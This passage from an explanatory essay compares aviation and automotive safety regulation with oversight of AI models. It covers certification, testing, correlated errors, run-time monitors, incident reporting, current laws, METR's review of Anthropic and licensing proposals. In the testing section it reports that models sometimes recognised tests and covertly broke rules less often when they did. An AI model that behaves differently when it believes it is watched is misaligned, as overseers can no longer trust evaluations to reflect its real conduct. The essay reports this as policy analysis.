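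The FAA has no general rule for certifying learned software. It expects its existing regulations on aircraft systems to be adequate, but it doesn't expect the same of its guidance on how to show that software complies. For now, it settles this case by case in documents called issue papers. On September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts.

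Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. It is a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilots. The company chose it because little could go wrong. The software is at level D, the second-lowest of five safety levels, and the pilots can ignore its advice. Collins described the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance.

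European regulators also plan to start with less critical systems. They won't yet accept learned software at levels A and B, where an error could be catastrophic or hazardous. Their first proposed AI rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). An international standard for learned software, ED-324, was due in mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D at first. EUROCAE, one of the two bodies writing the standard, still listed it as under development in June 2026 in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

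The FAA worries that the draft standard focuses on how developers work and gives too little attention to the finished model. The agency wants measurements of the model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This brings the FAA's position closer to that of the critics of its process-based approach to conventional software.

### Approving a model with no fixed purpose

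Most chatbots are learned systems in the FAA's sense, because their weights stay the same between releases. Stored memories, new documents and added tools can still change what a model does. A defined purpose is a harder requirement for chatbots to meet. Collins could list the conditions in which its network would operate, but a chatbot's developer can't list everything people will ask for, so it can't know whether its tests cover the cases that matter.

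AI developers can test a model on enough tasks to show that it rarely fails, an advantage over aircraft makers, who can't test flight software for long enough to prove that it meets the limit of one in a billion. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one task in a million, a developer needs about 3 million tasks without a failure. At 10 cents a task, that costs $300,000 and might take days.

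The result holds only if the tests resemble real use, including use by people who try to make the model misbehave. A model with a better average score can also still fail at a particular task, a distinction the New Lines Institute (2026) makes when it judges language models by the standards for safety-critical systems. Testing can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a situation was a test, and that they covertly broke rules less often when they did. Unlike Volkswagen's emissions software, the models were not programmed to behave differently during tests.

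Research by Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford led to ACAS X, a newer collision warning system for aircraft. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, Kochenderfer says AI researchers have concentrated on building systems and given relatively little attention to evaluating them rigorously before deployment.

### Copies that check each other

Developers often have one copy of a model check another copy's work. This catches mistakes that vary from run to run. If each copy independently misses a certain bug half the time, three copies will all miss it one time in eight. But the copies share their weights, so if training left the model unable to recognize the bug, every copy will miss it every time. In this respect, two copies are more like two identical flight computers than two pilots.

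Using models from different companies helps less than it seems to, because the companies train on much of the same text. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance.

Safeguards of different kinds are more likely to fail independently than safeguards of the same kind. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transportation library, examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the learned system and a simpler system takes over if the learned one leaves safe limits. An AI agent's developer can do something similar by using ordinary software to block payments above a set amount, or by requiring a person to approve the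 deletion of files. These controls work whatever caused the model's mistake. They are easiest to build where someone can state the limit exactly, as an engineer can with a minimum altitude, and harder to build for a category like "dangerous biology advice", which nobody can define in one line of code.

### Reports, investigations and corrections

Airlines' data are useful because analysts can divide the number of events by flights or flight hours. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* suggests that the AI industry could learn from how airlines share safety data. To do that, the industry would need to agree on how to measure use. If a developer reports 10 incidents one year and 20 the next while use of its model triples, the incident rate has fallen by a third. But "use" could mean conversations, hours of agent work or completed tasks, and one long task by an agent with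 access to a company's servers may carry more risk than a million requests for recipes.

Incident reporting also depends on people recognizing a problem. Leaked data and deleted files are easy to recognize, but if a model gives worse answers on some subject, users might not notice or complain.

Some independent investigation of AI incidents already happens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it briefly investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Unlike the NTSB, METR has no legal power to demand evidence.

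AI developers could correct faults faster than either airlines or carmakers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user within hours. If the company has published the weights, though, it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, and those people can ignore a warning just as car owners can ignore a recall letter. A developer also can't fix a competitor's model that has the same weakness. That would take a regulator that could order the whole industry to act, as with an airworthiness directive.

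### What the law requires now

The European Union, California and New York all have laws covering the most capable general-purpose models. None requires government approval before release.

| | Approval before use | Who sets the safety standard | Deadline for reporting | Power to order a fix or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners (US) | Yes | FAA | Immediately, for accidents | Yes |
| Cars (US) | No | NHTSA | Five working days, for defects | Yes |
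| AI in the EU | No | The law sets duties; developers choose methods | Without undue delay, for serious incidents | Yes |
| AI in California | No | The developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| AI in New York, from January 2027 | No | The developer | 72 hours | No |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

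Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's law is similar. Both laws are weaker than the rules for cars, because a carmaker certifies that its vehicle meets the government's standards, whereas an AI developer also writes the standards it must meet. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, compared with about $139 million for a related series of violations by a carmaker.

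*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) criticizes leaving most safety checks of these systems to the companies that develop them or to evaluators those companies hire. The EU's powers of access could change that, if the Commission has enough experts to use them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research could leave less time to check each model before the next one arrives. The company both sets the threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it, much as Boeing decided how dangerous an MCAS failure would be.

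In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

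METR, which took no payment, also made its own estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

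Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The assessment says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important ones.

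Anthropic's reason is plausible, because evidence about how a company speeds up its research might help a rival do the same, whereas an accident report about frozen speed sensors doesn't help a rival build airliners faster. The FAA also sees trade secrets that it doesn't publish. The more important difference is that the FAA can act on what it sees, while METR saw the evidence but couldn't order anything. Outsiders also can't check METR's reasoning. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic reconsidered without any regulator requiring it to, and said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

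### The case for licensing

Under a licensing system, developers would need government permission to build or release their most capable models. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to run such a system. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarizes supporters' arguments that a general-purpose technology needs a regulator with a broad remit and that a single body could adapt its rules as AI changes.

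Licensing also lets a regulator stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, and it reduces the pressure to release a model before a competitor does. Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (University of California, Berkeley, 2020) examined whether competition was pushing aviation companies to cut corners on AI safety and found little sign of it. Companies were adopting AI slowly in safety-critical systems, partly because regulators demanded evidence that nobody yet knew how to produce.

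Aviation may not be a good guide for overseeing general-purpose AI. A plane crash is public and frightens passengers away from other airlines too, so companies gain from each other's safety. An AI failure may go unnoticed, or customers may blame a single company. The 737 MAX also shows that competition can distort safety decisions even under a strong regulator.

A more practical objection is that a licensing agency would have little to test against. Corrigan and colleagues expect a new agency to take years to fund and staff, and say that standards for evaluating AI don't exist yet. The agency might then delegate the work to the companies' own engineers, as the FAA did. But regulators can start before they have perfect tests. The Department of Commerce certified its first aircraft within a year of getting the power to do so, and improved its standards as it learned from crashes. Learning from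 accidents would be much riskier with a technology whose first serious accident could be catastrophic.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI models used in defense and other safety-critical systems should meet the risk limits that already apply to those systems. This is reasonable for a model that controls a weapon or a power station, but it leaves open what limit should apply to a chatbot that isn't connected to either.

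### The case for self-certification with strong reporting

Self-certification suits an AI model that changes every few months, because its developer can release new versions without waiting for a regulator. It also leaves testing to the people who know the model best. To match the system for cars, a government would have to write the standards, penalize false declarations and commission its own tests. Reporting rules would help it find faults that testing missed.

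*Catastrophic Liability* proposes that developers document their safety work and face liability for the harm they cause. Liability gives a company a reason to look for faults, but that incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $100 billion has no more to lose from causing $10 trillion of damage than from causing $100 billion. Liability also depends on someone tracing the harm back to the product, as it did with General Motors' ignition switch.

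The main weakness of this approach is that it corrects faults only after they appear. That is tolerable when each fault does limited harm, as most car defects do, but it offers little protection against a model whose first serious failure can't be reversed.

### The case for rules by sector

Corrigan and colleagues would rely on existing agencies, at least in the near term. The FAA can already refuse to certify an aircraft because of the AI in it, and it can change how pilots train. Existing agencies can act sooner than a new one, and they argue that teaching aviation experts about AI is easier than teaching AI experts about every industry. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* also favors building on existing rules and starting with low-risk uses, which would suit companies that already know how to work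 with the FAA.

This approach supplies much of what general-purpose AI lacks. A model that reads X-rays, for example, has a defined purpose, known types of error and a natural measure of exposure, the number of scans. But agencies need expertise as well as legal authority. Corrigan and colleagues doubted that the FAA employed the AI specialists it would need, and other agencies probably have the same problem.

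Regulating AI by sector also leaves gaps. Corrigan and colleagues accept that some chatbots don't fall neatly under any agency, and they don't rule out new powers to cover them. Faults in a model that many industries share could be hard to spot, because each agency would see only the failures in its own field, just as each carmaker saw only the Takata airbag failures in its own cars. And no sector's regulator is responsible for what happens inside an AI company before release, including the acceleration that METR studied.

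### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on November 30, 2026. They want AI companies to agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). One advantage is that nobody has to calculate the probability of a disaster first.

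The companies would need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. If it gave every one a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) argues that the measure, perplexity, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could also stay within the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text. A limit based on several measures, including tests of dangerous skills, would be harder to get around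 but also harder to agree on.

Carmakers kept their 2016 pledge on automatic braking, but the pledge set an easy standard. AI companies would have the same incentive to agree on limits they expected to meet anyway. And unless a government enforced the agreement, a company that thought its rivals were cheating could leave.
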